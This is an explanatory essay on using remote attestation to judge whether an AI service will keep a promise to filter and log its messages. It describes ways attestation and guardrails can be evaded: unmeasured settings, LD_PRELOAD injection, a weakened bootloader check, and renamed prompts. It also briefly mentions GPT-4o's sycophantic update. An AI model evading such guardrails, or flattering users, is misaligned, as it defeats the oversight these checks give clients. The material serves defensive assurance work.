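# Remote attestation of running code as grounds for trusting an AI's future behavior

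## What remote attestation is and what it reports

In remote attestation, a machine gives a distant party signed evidence of the software loaded on it. The evidence is a report, a short block of data that contains cryptographic fingerprints of the loaded code, usually some version numbers, and a signature from a key that the hardware protects. The recipient can check the signature, compare the fingerprints with the expected ones, and decide whether to keep dealing with the machine. For example, a bank might refuse to transact with a system that fails the check, or a manufacturer might release the key to an encrypted machine-learning model only to devices that pass it. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, lists both among the typical uses. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, issued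 the document as RFC 9334, and most of the field's vocabulary comes from it.

Attestation relies on hardware because software cannot reliably report on its own integrity. *Trusted Platform Module Evolution* (Osborn and Challener, 2013) traces the first mass-market design to the malware of the late 1990s. A malicious program that runs with the same privileges as the antivirus software can disable it, and a compromised machine can return whatever answer its attacker has programmed. An industry consortium, the Trusted Computing Group, responded with the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip on the motherboard that keeps its records outside main memory and was meant to add no more than a dollar to the price of a PC. The consortium still maintains the specification, and the current version of the *TPM 2.0 Library* dates from March 2026. Newer designs build similar functions into the processor.

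Suppose a company runs an AI service on its own servers, which makes the company the host. A client will use the service only if every message the AI sends out passes through a filter whose source code the company has published, and a log records every message. The company promises both for 90 days. The client cannot enter the server room, so it hires a security firm to examine the machine's reports. The firm is the verifier, and the client, which acts on the firm's findings, is the relying party.

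### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash function takes input of any length and returns a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, returns 32 bytes whether the input is a sentence or an operating system. Changing one character of the input produces a very different output, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 output, so the hash can be used to identify the input. A measurement is a hash of code or configuration that the hardware records when the machine loads that code or configuration.

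Measurements need a hash function that makes it hard to find a collision, meaning two inputs with the same hash. An attacker who can produce collisions may be able to swap an approved program for a malicious one without changing the measurement. Earlier TPMs relied on SHA-1, which was designed to withstand about 2^80 attempts at finding a collision. Osborn and Challener put the figure at around 2^61.5 by 2013, some 370,000 times fewer. Because of this weakness, Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay recommend TPM 2.0, which can use SHA-256, in *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*, an IETF guide for routers and similar equipment.

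A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Only the private key can produce a valid signature on a message, and anyone with the public key can check it. The check shows which key signed the message but not whose key it is. A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given holder. Certificates form chains. A chip vendor's root key signs a certificate for an intermediate key, the intermediate key signs one for the key in a particular device, and the device's key signs the report. A verifier who already has the vendor's root public key can check every link below it. No higher key certifies the root key. It is part of the root of trust, which is the hardware and keys that verifiers must assume are trustworthy because no later check can establish that they are.

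### Measured boot

A computer starts in stages. A small program in read-only memory loads a bootloader, the bootloader loads the kernel (the core of the operating system), and the kernel starts the applications. In measured boot, each stage hashes the next one before handing over control and sends the hash to a register in the TPM. Software cannot write a value of its choosing into that register. The chip accepts only a command to extend it, which computes

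new value = H(old value || measurement)

where H is the hash function and || joins the two items end to end. A TPM has between eight and twenty-four of these registers, and in a sound design the only way to clear them is to start again from the first trusted code.

Real hashes are too long to follow by eye, so this example uses a toy function on three-digit numbers. It multiplies the register's old value by 7, adds the measurement, and keeps the last three digits. The register starts at 000. The approved bootloader measures 412, the approved kernel 958, and the message filter 137. Then someone alters the kernel, and its measurement changes to 206.

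| Stage measured | Approved software | Register after it | With altered kernel | Register after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootloader | 412 | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| Kernel | 958 | 842 | 206 | 090 |
| Message filter | 137 | 031 | 137 | 767 |

The filter is identical in both runs, but the final values differ because each step uses the old register value to compute the new one. Order also matters, and extending the register with the kernel before the bootloader gives a final value of 963.

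The bootloader measured the altered kernel before running it, so the register already holds 090 when the kernel takes control, and the chip provides no way to undo the measurement. To hide the change, the kernel would have to find a further extension that takes the register from 090 to 031. This is easy in the toy example, where a false measurement of 401 works (7 × 90 + 401 = 1031). With SHA-256, the kernel would have to find an input that hashes to a value fixed in advance, and nobody knows how to do that.

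No earlier stage measures the read-only program at the start, so the verifier has to assume that it is sound. Fedorkow and colleagues write that if an attacker can subvert the first measurement, none of the remaining ones can be trusted, and the TPM cannot help.

A single final value is enough when the same code loads in the same order every time, as it does early in start-up. But operating systems start programs in varying order, and one register may combine thousands of measurements, so there may never be one correct final value. The machine therefore also keeps a log of each measurement. The log is unsigned, but the verifier can check it by replaying the extensions and comparing the result with the register value in the signed report. If they match, the verifier can go through the entries one by one.

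Measured boot is easy to confuse with secure boot. Under secure boot, the firmware checks the signature on the next piece of software and refuses to run it if the check fails. wolfSSL's *Measured Boot using wolfBoot* notes that the result of this check is not available to the running system afterwards. Measured boot records what was loaded but doesn't block anything. A machine with an altered kernel starts and runs as usual, and the change is found only when somebody reads the register and compares it with the expected value. Osborn and Challener call measured boot much more comprehensive than secure boot. It does cover more, but it offers protection only if somebody checks the record. A machine can use both, and by convention one TPM register records the keys and settings that secure boot relied on.

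### Enclaves and confidential virtual machines

A TPM measures the host's operating system along with everything else, and it does not stop the host's administrators from reading or changing memory once the machine is running. The client in the example therefore still has to trust the host, which it would rather not do. A trusted execution environment (TEE) reduces this problem. It is an area of a processor that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine and can attest to what was loaded in it. The host's operating system stays outside the TEE, so the verifier no longer needs to approve it.

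The smaller kind of TEE is the enclave. *Flexible remote attestation of pre-SNP SEV VMs using SGX enclaves* (2023) describes Intel's version, SGX, as a protected range of memory inside an otherwise untrusted process. The enclave still depends on the untrusted operating system for system calls, the requests a program makes to open a file or use the network. The larger kind is the confidential virtual machine, which holds a complete guest operating system and its applications. According to *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (2023), AMD introduced this approach in 2016 with a technology that encrypts the whole virtual machine rather than part of one application. The current products are AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX. Inside a confidential virtual machine, the chain from the last section starts over, with the hardware measuring the guest's firmware and the firmware measuring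 the guest's kernel.

The choice between an enclave and a confidential virtual machine depends on the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. An enclave keeps it small, but programmers have often had to rework their software to fit. A confidential virtual machine runs existing software unchanged, but it puts a whole operating system inside the boundary, along with anyone who has administrator's rights there. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *EnclaveX*, describe how an administrator of Kubernetes, a common system for managing software in data centers, can use a routine command to open a session inside a confidential virtual machine and reach sensitive data. To prevent this, they add a module to the virtual machine's kernel that measures the application itself, and a separate service releases keys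 only to an application with an approved measurement. Two of the four researchers have ties to Scontain, a vendor in this field, but the administrator's access does not depend on any vendor's product.

Neither kind of TEE should sign its own report, since code that held the signing key could forge one. On Intel TDX, as Schambach and colleagues describe it, the virtual machine first gets an unsigned report from the TDX module. It passes the report to a quoting enclave, a separate enclave on the host whose only role here is to sign it. Intel's certificates authenticate the quoting enclave's key. The virtual machine then receives the signed report, which Intel calls a quote, and forwards it to whoever requested it.

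### Adding the graphics processor

The message filter can run on an ordinary processor, but the AI model behind it most likely runs on graphics processors, which the main processor's report does not describe. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) studied NVIDIA's protection for its H100 chip in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* and explain that it needs a confidential virtual machine on the main processor. The graphics processor must hold code and data unencrypted in its own memory to compute, and the connection between the two processors is exposed to the host. The graphics processor and the driver in the virtual machine therefore negotiate a shared secret, from which they derive the keys that encrypt the traffic between them.

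The graphics processor produces its own report. Software inside the virtual machine sends it a nonce, a random number used only once. The chip returns a report that contains its measurements and the nonce, signed with an attestation key that it generated during start-up. A second key, which NVIDIA burned into the chip at the factory, certifies the first. The checking software verifies the certificate chain and uses an NVIDIA service to see whether any certificate has been revoked. It then reads the driver and firmware versions from the report, fetches NVIDIA's reference values for those versions, and compares each measurement with its reference value. If all match, the verifier can treat the device as a genuine NVIDIA chip in its protected mode and in an expected state.

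The result is two reports, signed by different vendors, that have to be combined. Birkholz and colleagues call a system with this structure a composite device. Their example is a large router in which each slot produces its own evidence and a main slot collects it and passes it to the verifier. In the AI service, the confidential virtual machine can act as the main slot. It may check the graphics processor's report itself, in which case the outside verifier relies on the measurement of the code that did the checking. Or it may forward both reports, as in the system of Schambach and colleagues, where a key service that itself runs in a TEE receives them together. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a similar pairing on newer hardware, with the further safeguard that the graphics processor releases its session keys only after the attestation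 chain validates.

Public knowledge of NVIDIA's half is limited. Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct the design from patents, open driver code and intercepted communications. They found that NVIDIA named one part of the chip as performing attestation in a talk and a different part in its patents.

### The parties and one exchange

The IETF architecture gives each participant a role according to what it produces or uses. The roles map onto the 90-day agreement as follows.

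| Role | Task | In the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the evidence, here the reports | The confidential virtual machine and its graphics processor |
| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware and its keys | The chip vendors, such as Intel and NVIDIA |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected measurements | The security firm for the filter, the vendors for their firmware |
| Verifier | Appraises the evidence | The security firm |
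| Relying party | Acts on the result | The client |

One organization may hold several roles, as the firm does here. It compiles the filter from the published source and computes the measurement itself, because using a reference value from the company would mean relying on the company's word again. The architecture also separates the firm's policy on which measurements are acceptable from the client's policy on how to act on the result.

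On the first day of the agreement the exchange runs like this, following the order that Fedorkow and colleagues lay down for network equipment:

1. The firm generates a fresh nonce and sends it to the virtual machine.
2. The machine obtains a report that contains its measurements and the nonce, with a signature from the attestation key. It does the same for the graphics processor.
3. The machine sends back the reports, the certificates and the log.
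4. The firm follows the certificates up to the vendors' root keys and checks the signatures. A bad signature ends the matter.
5. The firm compares the nonce in each report with the one it sent for that report. A mismatch suggests that somebody has replayed an old report.
6. The firm replays the log, checks the result against the signed values, and compares the entries that matter with its reference values.
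7. The firm sends its result to the client, and the client decides whether to send work to the service.

The nonce shows only that the signature is recent, because the machine could not have signed the nonce before the firm generated it minutes ago. The measurements may be much older, since the machine took them when it loaded the software, perhaps weeks before. The agreement's expiry rules should set how old a report can get before the client stops relying on it.

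If every check succeeds, the firm knows that a key certified by this vendor signed this measurement in answer to this nonce. To conclude that the published filter is loaded on that machine, the firm must also assume that the hardware measures and reports correctly and that the measurement covers the filter. To conclude that the filter does what the client wants, somebody must have studied the filter. Fedorkow and colleagues give the goal of attestation as assurance that a device's software and configuration were authentic and unmodified when it started. They leave it to the device's owner to determine whether the software is right for the job. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trustworthiness, a quality of the other system, from trust, a choice one makes about that system.

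So on day one the client can have good evidence about which program the company loaded. But the company's promise covers every message until day 90, and the report doesn't describe any of them.

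## Stating what must hold for a report to support future conduct

The client in the example might want to know three things about the AI service. "This machine has loaded the published filter" is a claim about the machine's present state. "Yesterday's message went through the published filter" is a claim about a past computation. "Every message until day 90 will go through the published filter" is a future-conduct claim, a statement that a system will or will not do a specified thing over a specified period. If the hardware is trustworthy, a signature can settle the first two claims but not the third, which is the one the company promised.

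### State, past computation and future conduct

The exchange on day one settles the claim about state only for the moment of measurement. In *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation*, De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon (2020) studied small devices, such as energy sensors, that hash their program memory whenever a verifier asks. If the verifier asks once per billing period, malware can replace the sensor's program, send false readings for weeks, and restore the approved program just before the next check, so every check succeeds. They propose a hardware component that logs when the program memory last changed and includes that time in the signed response, so the verifier learns how long the current program has been in place. The log covers only the past, and they note that attestation "does not prevent future binary modifications".

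To support a claim about a past computation, the attested program must tie each output to the program's measurement. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this, described in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. Its setting is close to the 90-day agreement. A developer runs a private AI agent and claims to apply a public guardrail, a filter that checks the agent's outputs and intermediate steps. An open-source wrapper program contains the guardrail. The TEE measures the wrapper when it loads, before the developer's agent enters as a secret input. For a request x, the wrapper runs the agent under the guardrail, obtains a response r, and requests a report containing the wrapper's measurement and Hash(x, r). The user recomputes the hash and compares the measurement with the one expected from the public source. If both match, the measured wrapper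 produced this response to this request.

The researchers then tried to get past verification by altering the guardrail's code in 10 trials, the report in 100 and the response in 100. Verification caught every change. Producing a report took about a tenth of a second, and running the agent and guardrail inside the TEE slowed them by 25 to 38 percent. Those delays are short enough that the client could reasonably ask for a proof with every message.

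Such proofs would be much better evidence than a single report on day one, but they cover only the messages that the client sees. In the threat model of Jin and colleagues, the developer may also send responses that never went through the guardrail. The client can reject any that it receives without a valid proof, but it never learns of those sent to somebody else. The proofs therefore can't show the client that the company kept its promise to filter every outgoing message.

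A signature cannot guarantee future conduct, because it covers only data that exist at signing. The messages of day 60 do not exist on day one, so they cannot be hashed. The company could sign a statement about day 60, but the signature would only prove that the company made the statement. Birkholz and colleagues point out that even the state the report describes may change immediately afterwards.

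The report is still useful for prediction because a program is a rule for what a machine will do next. Someone who knows the rule and has reason to think the machine will keep following it can predict something about its behavior on day 60. That prediction depends on premises beyond the report itself.

### Five premises

| Premise | What it requires in the agreement | One way it could fail |
|---|---|---|
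| Honest root of trust | The chips measure and sign correctly, and nobody else holds their keys | An attacker extracts a signing key and forges reports |
| Coverage | The measurement includes everything that shapes the promised conduct | The company edits a settings file that the hardware never measured |
| Behavior | The measured code filters and logs correctly on all the inputs it will meet in 90 days | A message in an unusual format slips past the filter |
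| Persistence | The same code and stored state stay in place until day 90 | The company restarts the machine with an older version on day 40 |
| No outside copies | No other copy of the AI sends messages outside the terms | The company runs a second copy on a server without the filter |

The report does not establish any of these premises by itself. To assess the root of trust, the client depends on the manufacturer's endorsement and on whatever outside researchers have learned about the chip.

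How much the measurement must cover depends on the promise. Jin and colleagues leave the agent unmeasured because developers want to keep it private. This is acceptable as long as the agent cannot interfere with the wrapper. An agent that could run arbitrary commands inside the enclave could bypass the guardrail, so they suggest limiting it to prompts, which cannot execute. The same reasoning applies to the client. If the promise is that every message passes through a filter, the measurement need only cover the filter and the code that sends messages, whatever the AI model does. To support a promise that the AI will never mislead anyone, it would also have to cover the model, its instructions and its sources of information.

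The behavior premise is also harder to establish when the promise is more ambitious. In tests by Jin and colleagues, one guardrail, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54 percent of the unsafe examples. A valid proof that a message went through it would be little evidence that the message was safe, and Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise such a proof as a proof of safety. The company in the example promised only that messages pass through the filter, so the client should not read the agreement as a promise that harmful messages never get out.

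The premise about outside copies is easy to overlook because a report describes one machine. The client needs this premise because the company's promise covers the whole service. If the promise covered only messages from that machine, the client could drop it.

### How the doubts combine

Suppose the client wants a probability that the company will keep its promise. Write "conduct" for the promised behavior over the full 90 days and "code" for whatever program the machine has loaded. Then

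P(conduct | report) = Σ P(conduct | code, report) × P(code | report)

where the vertical bar means "given" and the sum runs over every program that might be loaded. These include the published filter, an altered version of it, and no filter at all.

Attestation provides evidence about the second factor. Before the report arrives, the client may think all three possibilities likely. A valid report shifts most of the probability to the published filter. The size of the shift depends on how easily somebody could have forged the report. The first factor needs other evidence, such as a review of the source code, tests, or controls on who can install updates.

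If the attestation were perfect, the published code would have probability 1 and the sum would reduce to one term, P(conduct | published code, report). If the published code has a bug that lets some messages skip the filter, and such messages are likely to come up within 90 days, that term is low and so is the client's answer. Better hardware brings the client's answer closer to this term but does not raise the term. If "code" means only what the measurement covers, the premise that the root of trust is honest belongs to the second factor, and the other four premises belong to the first.

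The client can rarely estimate how an unknown program would behave, so it can keep only the term for the published code and drop the rest. Because no dropped term is negative, the remaining product is a lower bound on the probability that the company keeps its promise.

The second formula, the union bound, works from the list of premises:

P(at least one premise fails) ≤ the sum of P(premise fails) over all the premises

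If two premises fail together, the sum on the right counts that case twice, so it may be too high but cannot be too low. The bound holds whether or not the failures are independent, and here they probably aren't. For example, a host that has extracted a signing key can forge reports and use them to hide a change of code.

*Logic and Probability* (2013), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the same result for arguments in general. If a conclusion follows logically from its premises, its uncertainty cannot exceed the sum of theirs. It can equal that sum when the premises are consistent and the argument needs every one of them. So a client that knows how uncertain each premise is, but not how those uncertainties are related, cannot safely assume that the conclusion's uncertainty is lower than the sum.

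In practice the bound is demanding. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied it to part of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Their argument was that an AI system lacked the ability to help with cyberattacks, and the part they examined had seven components. To reach 95 percent confidence overall, they needed about 99.3 percent in each component, because 5 percent of doubt split equally among seven leaves about 0.7 percent each. Multiplying the seven confidences, which assumes independence, gave the same figure. They expect such confidence to be very hard to reach where a component involves a judgement about uncertain future outcomes. By the same arithmetic, the client's five premises would each be allowed 1 percent of doubt, and most of them concern the future.

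Adding the doubts can also be too pessimistic. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which sets out the method that Barrett and colleagues used, describes the method as sound but often highly conservative. This is partly because failures overlap, and partly because the promise can still hold when a premise fails, for instance if the company makes a harmless edit to an unmeasured settings file. If the doubts add up to 1 or more, the bound is useless.

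Omitting a necessary premise is more dangerous than including an unnecessary one. The bound covers only the listed premises, so a client that forgot about outside copies would get a reassuringly low number for an argument that doesn't reach its conclusion. An unnecessary premise only makes the total higher than it has to be. The wording of the promise determines which premises are necessary, so the client should settle the wording first. The client may even prefer a weaker promise, since Barrett and colleagues point out that a developer can have more confidence in a modest claim than in a very strong one. The client might accept either "no unfiltered message in 90 days" or "at most one unfiltered message in a million", and the evidence for the second could be much better.

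### Promises to refrain and promises to perform

The kind of promise matters too. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, divided the properties one might want to prove about a program into safety properties, which state that something will not happen, and liveness properties, which state that something must happen. "Safety" here has no particular connection with harm. A safety property of one of his example programs is that it never adds a message to a full buffer. An example of a liveness property is that a program eventually finishes.

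Alpern and Schneider (1985) formalized the distinction between safety and liveness properties in *Defining Liveness*. They treat one run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property P as a set of such sequences. Let σ be a full run, σᵢ its first i states, α any finite beginning, and β any infinite continuation.

- P is a safety property if, for every σ outside P, there is some i such that σᵢβ is outside P for every β.
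- P is a liveness property if, for every α, there is some β such that αβ is in P.

A run that breaks a safety property does so at an identifiable point, such as when an unfiltered message goes out, and nothing later can repair it. A liveness property can still be satisfied after any finite run. However long a client has waited for a reply, the reply may still come. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the service answers every request, and only with filtered messages" combines the requirement never to send anything unfiltered with the requirement to answer every request eventually.

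A program can keep the first of these promises by not acting. If the only routine that sends messages must run the filter first, no message leaves the program unfiltered. Lamport proves safety properties by showing that the program starts in an acceptable state and that every step from an acceptable state leads to another. The proof still holds if the host pauses the program, because a paused program takes no steps.

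The program can keep its promise to answer only if it runs. Lamport's model lets a single process run forever while the others wait. This makes no difference to his safety proofs, but he has to rule it out before he can prove liveness. In the agreement, the company decides what runs on its servers and can switch the machine off. Attestation therefore cannot guarantee that the program will answer, however good the code is.

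Deadlines complicate the classification. "Every request gets a reply within an hour" is formally a safety property if the states include a clock, because a missed deadline cannot be repaired. Yet the host can cause that breach by cutting the power. Since everything in a 90-day agreement has a deadline, the client may find it simpler and more useful to ask whether a machine that stays off would keep the promise. It would keep a promise to send no unfiltered messages, but not a promise to answer requests.

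The filtering half of the company's promise passes this test. The logging half passes only if the program logs each message before sending it, because otherwise the host can cut the power after a message is sent but before it is logged. Even then, the host could delete the log from its own disk while the program is off, so a safer design sends each entry to the client and waits for confirmation before releasing the message.

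### Keeping a finding attached to the tested system

The behavior premise depends on somebody having examined the code, and the client can use the examiner's finding only if it concerns the code now in service. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) define this condition precisely in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*. An identifier, such as a product name or a hash, refers to a configuration of the system. It is stable over a context, such as a period of time or a group of users, if it refers to the same configuration throughout. A claim is bound if its identifier refers to an actual configuration and is stable over the context in which people will use the claim. Otherwise it is unbound. An unbound claim may be true of the system that somebody tested, but nobody can later tell from the identifier which system that was.

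A product name does not reliably identify the system behind it. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, and the company withdrew it within four days. The name stayed the same, so researchers who had tested the model days earlier could not tell whether their findings still applied. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 responses from six OpenAI model names between March and May 2026 and recorded a code that supposedly identifies the configuration behind each response. Even under the most stable name, a dated version that customers treat as fixed, the responses carried 37 different codes. OpenAI has not documented exactly what the code represents, and some of the differences may not affect behavior, but outsiders cannot tell which ones do.

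Attestation addresses this problem because a measurement is a far better identifier than a name. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that claims about an attested configuration stay bound as long as the attestation infrastructure remains intact. They exclude cases where a provider controls all of that infrastructure. Their argument also assumes that any change in the configuration changes the report, which is true only of the parts that the hardware measures. They say a configuration can include model weights, system prompts, safety filters, tools, hardware and request routing.

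A bound claim can still be false, because binding only specifies which system the claim is about. For the agreement, the security firm should attach its finding to the filter's measurement (137 in the toy example) rather than to the service's name. If the filter's entry in a later log is 138, the finding no longer applies, even if the company still sells the service under the same name.

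## Checking what the measurement covers and which machine it describes

The coverage premise requires the measurement to include everything that shapes the promised conduct. The security firm cannot check this from the report alone, because a hash contains no list of what went into it. The firm has to list everything that affects the service's behavior and then find out whether changing each item would change the measurement.

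### Making the inventory

The firm can build the list by following one message through the service, from the request that prompts it until it leaves the machine, and writing down every program, file, setting and outside reply the service uses. It then adds whatever ran before the first request, such as firmware and start-up scripts. Real lists are long. For example, when the security company NCC Group (2025) reviewed an AI service for WhatsApp, the items it examined included the choice of model, the prompt templates, a second model that checks outputs, the graphics processor settings, the logging and the bootloader.

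For each item, the firm records who can change it and when the service loads it, then marks it as measured, checked or open. A change to a measured item alters the report. Measured code compares a checked item with a built-in hash or limits what it may contain, and stops if the check fails. The host can change an open item without affecting the report, so an open item is acceptable only if no value the host could give it would break the promise.

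For the 90-day agreement the list might begin like this:

| Item | How a report can cover it | Could it break the promise to filter and log? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Measured code checks their hash | No, if the file holds only numbers |
| System prompt (the model's standing instructions) | Hash it with the configuration | No |
| Filter and its rules | Measure them directly | Yes |
| Tools the AI can use | Measure their code | Yes, if a tool can send messages itself |
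| Retrieval data (documents the AI looks up) | Hash a snapshot, again after each update | Only if the filter reads them too |
| Sampling settings (how randomly the model picks words) | Hash them with the configuration | No |
| Feature flags (switches for optional functions) | Fix them in the measured configuration | Yes, if one turns off the filter or the log |
| Serving code | Measure it directly | Yes |
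| Outside services | Only through their own reports | Yes, if the filter or the log depends on one |

If the promise were about the content of the AI's answers, every "no" in the last column would become a "yes". Sokolov (2026) points out in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* that a report can confirm the model version only if the machine measures the model itself, which not all deployments do. If the client also wanted to rerun the model and confirm that it produced a given answer, the machine would have to record the sampling settings and the state of the random number generator. The rerun would also need the same numerical software, because computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total.

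Last, the firm tests the list by changing each item in turn on a trial machine and checking that either the report changes or the service refuses to start.

### Valid measurements that leave things out

Suppose the message filter reads a settings file when it starts, and one line in the file can switch filtering off. If nothing measures the file, the register in the toy example ends at 031 whether filtering is on or off. The hardware has worked correctly and the report is valid, but the measurement is incomplete.

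An audit of WhatsApp found several real cases. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that Meta, its owner, cannot read them. To still offer AI summaries of chats, Meta runs the AI in confidential virtual machines, and the user's phone checks a report before it sends anything. In February 2025, before the launch, six consultants from the security firm Trail of Bits spent twelve person-weeks examining the system, with full access to its source code and machines. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes 28 issues, including eight of high severity.

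One of the eight involved a disk image of settings and certificates that the host supplied and the attestation did not measure. A file on it set environment variables, which are named values that programs read when they start. On Linux, a variable called LD_PRELOAD makes a program load an extra code library before its own. A Meta engineer with access to the host could have set that variable, hidden a malicious library on the same disk under an innocent name, and run any code inside the virtual machine with full privileges. The phone would have accepted the report because every measured byte would still have been as expected.

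The launch measurement also did not cover the tables that describe the machine's hardware to the guest operating system. These tables can contain small programs, which the guest runs as it starts. In a test, the consultants added a table whose program wrote a value of their choice into the guest's memory, and the measurement stayed the same.

To close these gaps, Meta limited the virtual machine to a fixed set of variables, with values of at most 50 characters and no special symbols except dots, dashes and underscores. Meta also added the expected hash of the hardware tables to the launch measurement, and a new bootloader checks the host's table against it.

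A check is useful only if its failure stops the service. Meta designed the virtual machine to verify its model files against a public log of approved hashes. When the consultants altered a file, the check printed an error, but the main service still started because a dependency was missing from the start-up configuration. The virtual machines that ran the AI models also did not verify the reports from their own graphics processors. Meta fixed both problems.

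The audit also explains the table's condition on model weights. Meta stored its weights in pickle files, which can contain instructions that run when a program loads them. Somebody who could replace such a file could therefore run new code, which might bypass a filter. Meta moved to software that does not load pickle files.

According to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), Meta completely fixed 16 of the issues before launch, partly fixed four, and left eight less serious ones open. Trail of Bits attributes the issues to implementation rather than to the idea of a TEE, and expects other deployments to repeat them. The consultants found them by reading code and attacking test machines. Checking valid attestation reports on a phone would not have revealed any of them, however many were checked. The client should therefore insist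 that its security firm get similar access before the 90 days begin.

### Hashes that match more than one model

Even when the machine hashes the model, two different models can have the same hash if the hashing rule leaves something out. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, warns that this could happen if a company that wants to hide its model's structure doesn't specify how the weights are arranged, or hashes them too early in the loading process.

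Two models can behave differently but have the same hash if the hashing rule doesn't record how their numbers are arranged in a grid. Suppose the rule hashes the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 in that order. Filling the grid row by row gives rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and filling it column by column gives rows (1, 3) and (2, 4). Multiplying the first grid by the input (1, 0) produces (1, 3), and multiplying the second by the same input produces (1, 2).

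The timing of the hash matters because companies often round weights to fewer digits so that the model runs faster. If the machine hashes the weights before rounding them, the hash does not cover the rounding rule. A weight of 0.26 becomes 0.3 when rounded to the nearest tenth and 0.2 when rounded down, and across billions of weights such differences can change the model's behavior.

Hess and colleagues found a similar defect at WhatsApp. Meta's rule hashed the contents of each file in a folder, sorted the hashes alphabetically by file name, and hashed the sorted list, but it left out the names themselves. One folder held two prompts, one for summarizing long conversations and one for short ones. An engineer could have renamed the files so that the service used the short-conversation prompt for long conversations, without changing the folder's hash. Meta did not fix this, replying that such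 files cannot introduce unmeasured code and that its access controls make the attack harder. That reply may be adequate for WhatsApp's promise of privacy, but not for a promise about the quality or content of the answers, because a swapped prompt can change those without any new code.

None of these attacks breaks the hash function. A sound hashing rule covers names, grid shapes, number formats and order as well as values, and hashes the weights in the form the processor will use.

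### Changes after launch

A measurement describes a program as the machine loaded it. If an attacker later exploits a bug to rewrite part of the running program in memory, the register still contains the old value. Gloria Z adds that a compromised kernel can replace programs, libraries and settings after start-up, and that a program's presence does not guarantee that it runs. For example, the measurement could include the filter even if messages bypass it.

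The easiest defense is to remove tools an attacker could use. Gloria Z recommends a minimal system image, without a command shell, remote login or a tool for installing software. The measured start-up program can also do more of the checking. In a design by Tinfoil, which sells private AI services, that program enforces a measured configuration file, collects the graphics processors' reports and adds the results to the main report.

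Linux can also measure files as it uses them, through its Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA). Before the kernel runs a program or loads a library, IMA hashes the file, extends a TPM register with the hash and adds an entry to a log. The verifier replays the log as it does for measured boot. Sokolov mentions Keylime, which does this continuously by requesting signed register values and comparing them with reference values. Inside an AMD confidential virtual machine, IMA needs a virtual TPM because the hardware's own measurement stops at launch.

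With IMA, the security firm could discover that the company had replaced a library on day 20. But the firm needs a reference value for every file the machine may load, and each software update changes some of those values. Hashing the files also takes a little time. IMA misses changes that an attacker makes directly in memory, because the file on disk stays the same. The kernel does the measuring, so an attacker who controls the kernel can stop it from recording new entries, though the earlier ones remain.

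Many attacks corrupt a program's data so that it runs its own instructions in the wrong order, without altering any files or code. Control-flow attestation is meant to detect this by recording the path the program takes. Suppose block 1 of the message program receives a message, block 2 filters it, block 3 logs it and block 4 sends it. With the toy function from measured boot, the path 1, 2, 3, 4 gives 466. If an attacker makes the program jump from block 1 straight to block 3, the path gives 074, and the verifier can see that something went wrong.

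Control-flow attestation takes much more work than hashing files. Recording every jump slows the program down or requires extra hardware, and the verifier has to be able to tell which paths are legitimate. A loop that can run any number of times creates a new path for each number, so the number of paths grows quickly with the size of the program. The method would also miss an attacker who empties the filter's list of forbidden terms in memory, because a forbidden message would then take the same path as a harmless one. Control-flow attestation might be practical for the filter and the code that sends messages, but hardly for a whole operating system with an AI model on top.

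### Connecting a hash to source code

Reviewers read source code, but the machine measures the compiled program. Compiling the same source twice often produces different files, because the compiler version, the libraries and even the time of day can affect the output. A build is reproducible if the same inputs always give the same file, bit for bit. The firm can then compile the published filter, hash the result and expect to get 137. If the build isn't reproducible, the firm's hash may differ from the machine's even if the company is honest, and the firm can't tell whether the difference comes from the build process or a hidden change.

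Meta's virtual machine images were not reproducible, and Hess and colleagues show how an insider could have exploited this. The bootloader compares the hash of each start-up file with an approved 32-byte value. An engineer compiles a version that compares only the first 4 bytes and slips it into a routine update. The new bootloader passes every normal test, and Meta publishes its measurement as approved. The engineer then needs a malicious start-up file whose hash matches the approved value in the first 4 bytes. An ordinary computer can find one in about 2^32 (4.3 billion) attempts, whereas matching all 32 bytes would take about 2^256.

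Meta publishes the measurements of approved images in a log so that outside researchers can examine the images, but one altered instruction in a compiled system is very hard to spot without matching source code. At the time of the audit, the phones also did not check which log a measurement came from, so an insider could have registered a malicious image in an unmonitored test log. Meta corrected this, automated its builds and began recording the exact version of each component, but outsiders still could not fully reproduce the images by the end of the audit.

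Gloria Z describes a common substitute for when a fully reproducible build is too difficult, in which a build service such as GitHub Actions compiles the program and signs a statement of which source it used. The client then depends on the build service's honesty and security. For the agreement, the client should ask for reproducible builds of the filter, the logging code and the code that sends messages. The company can provide these builds without revealing its model.

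### Version labels from the provider

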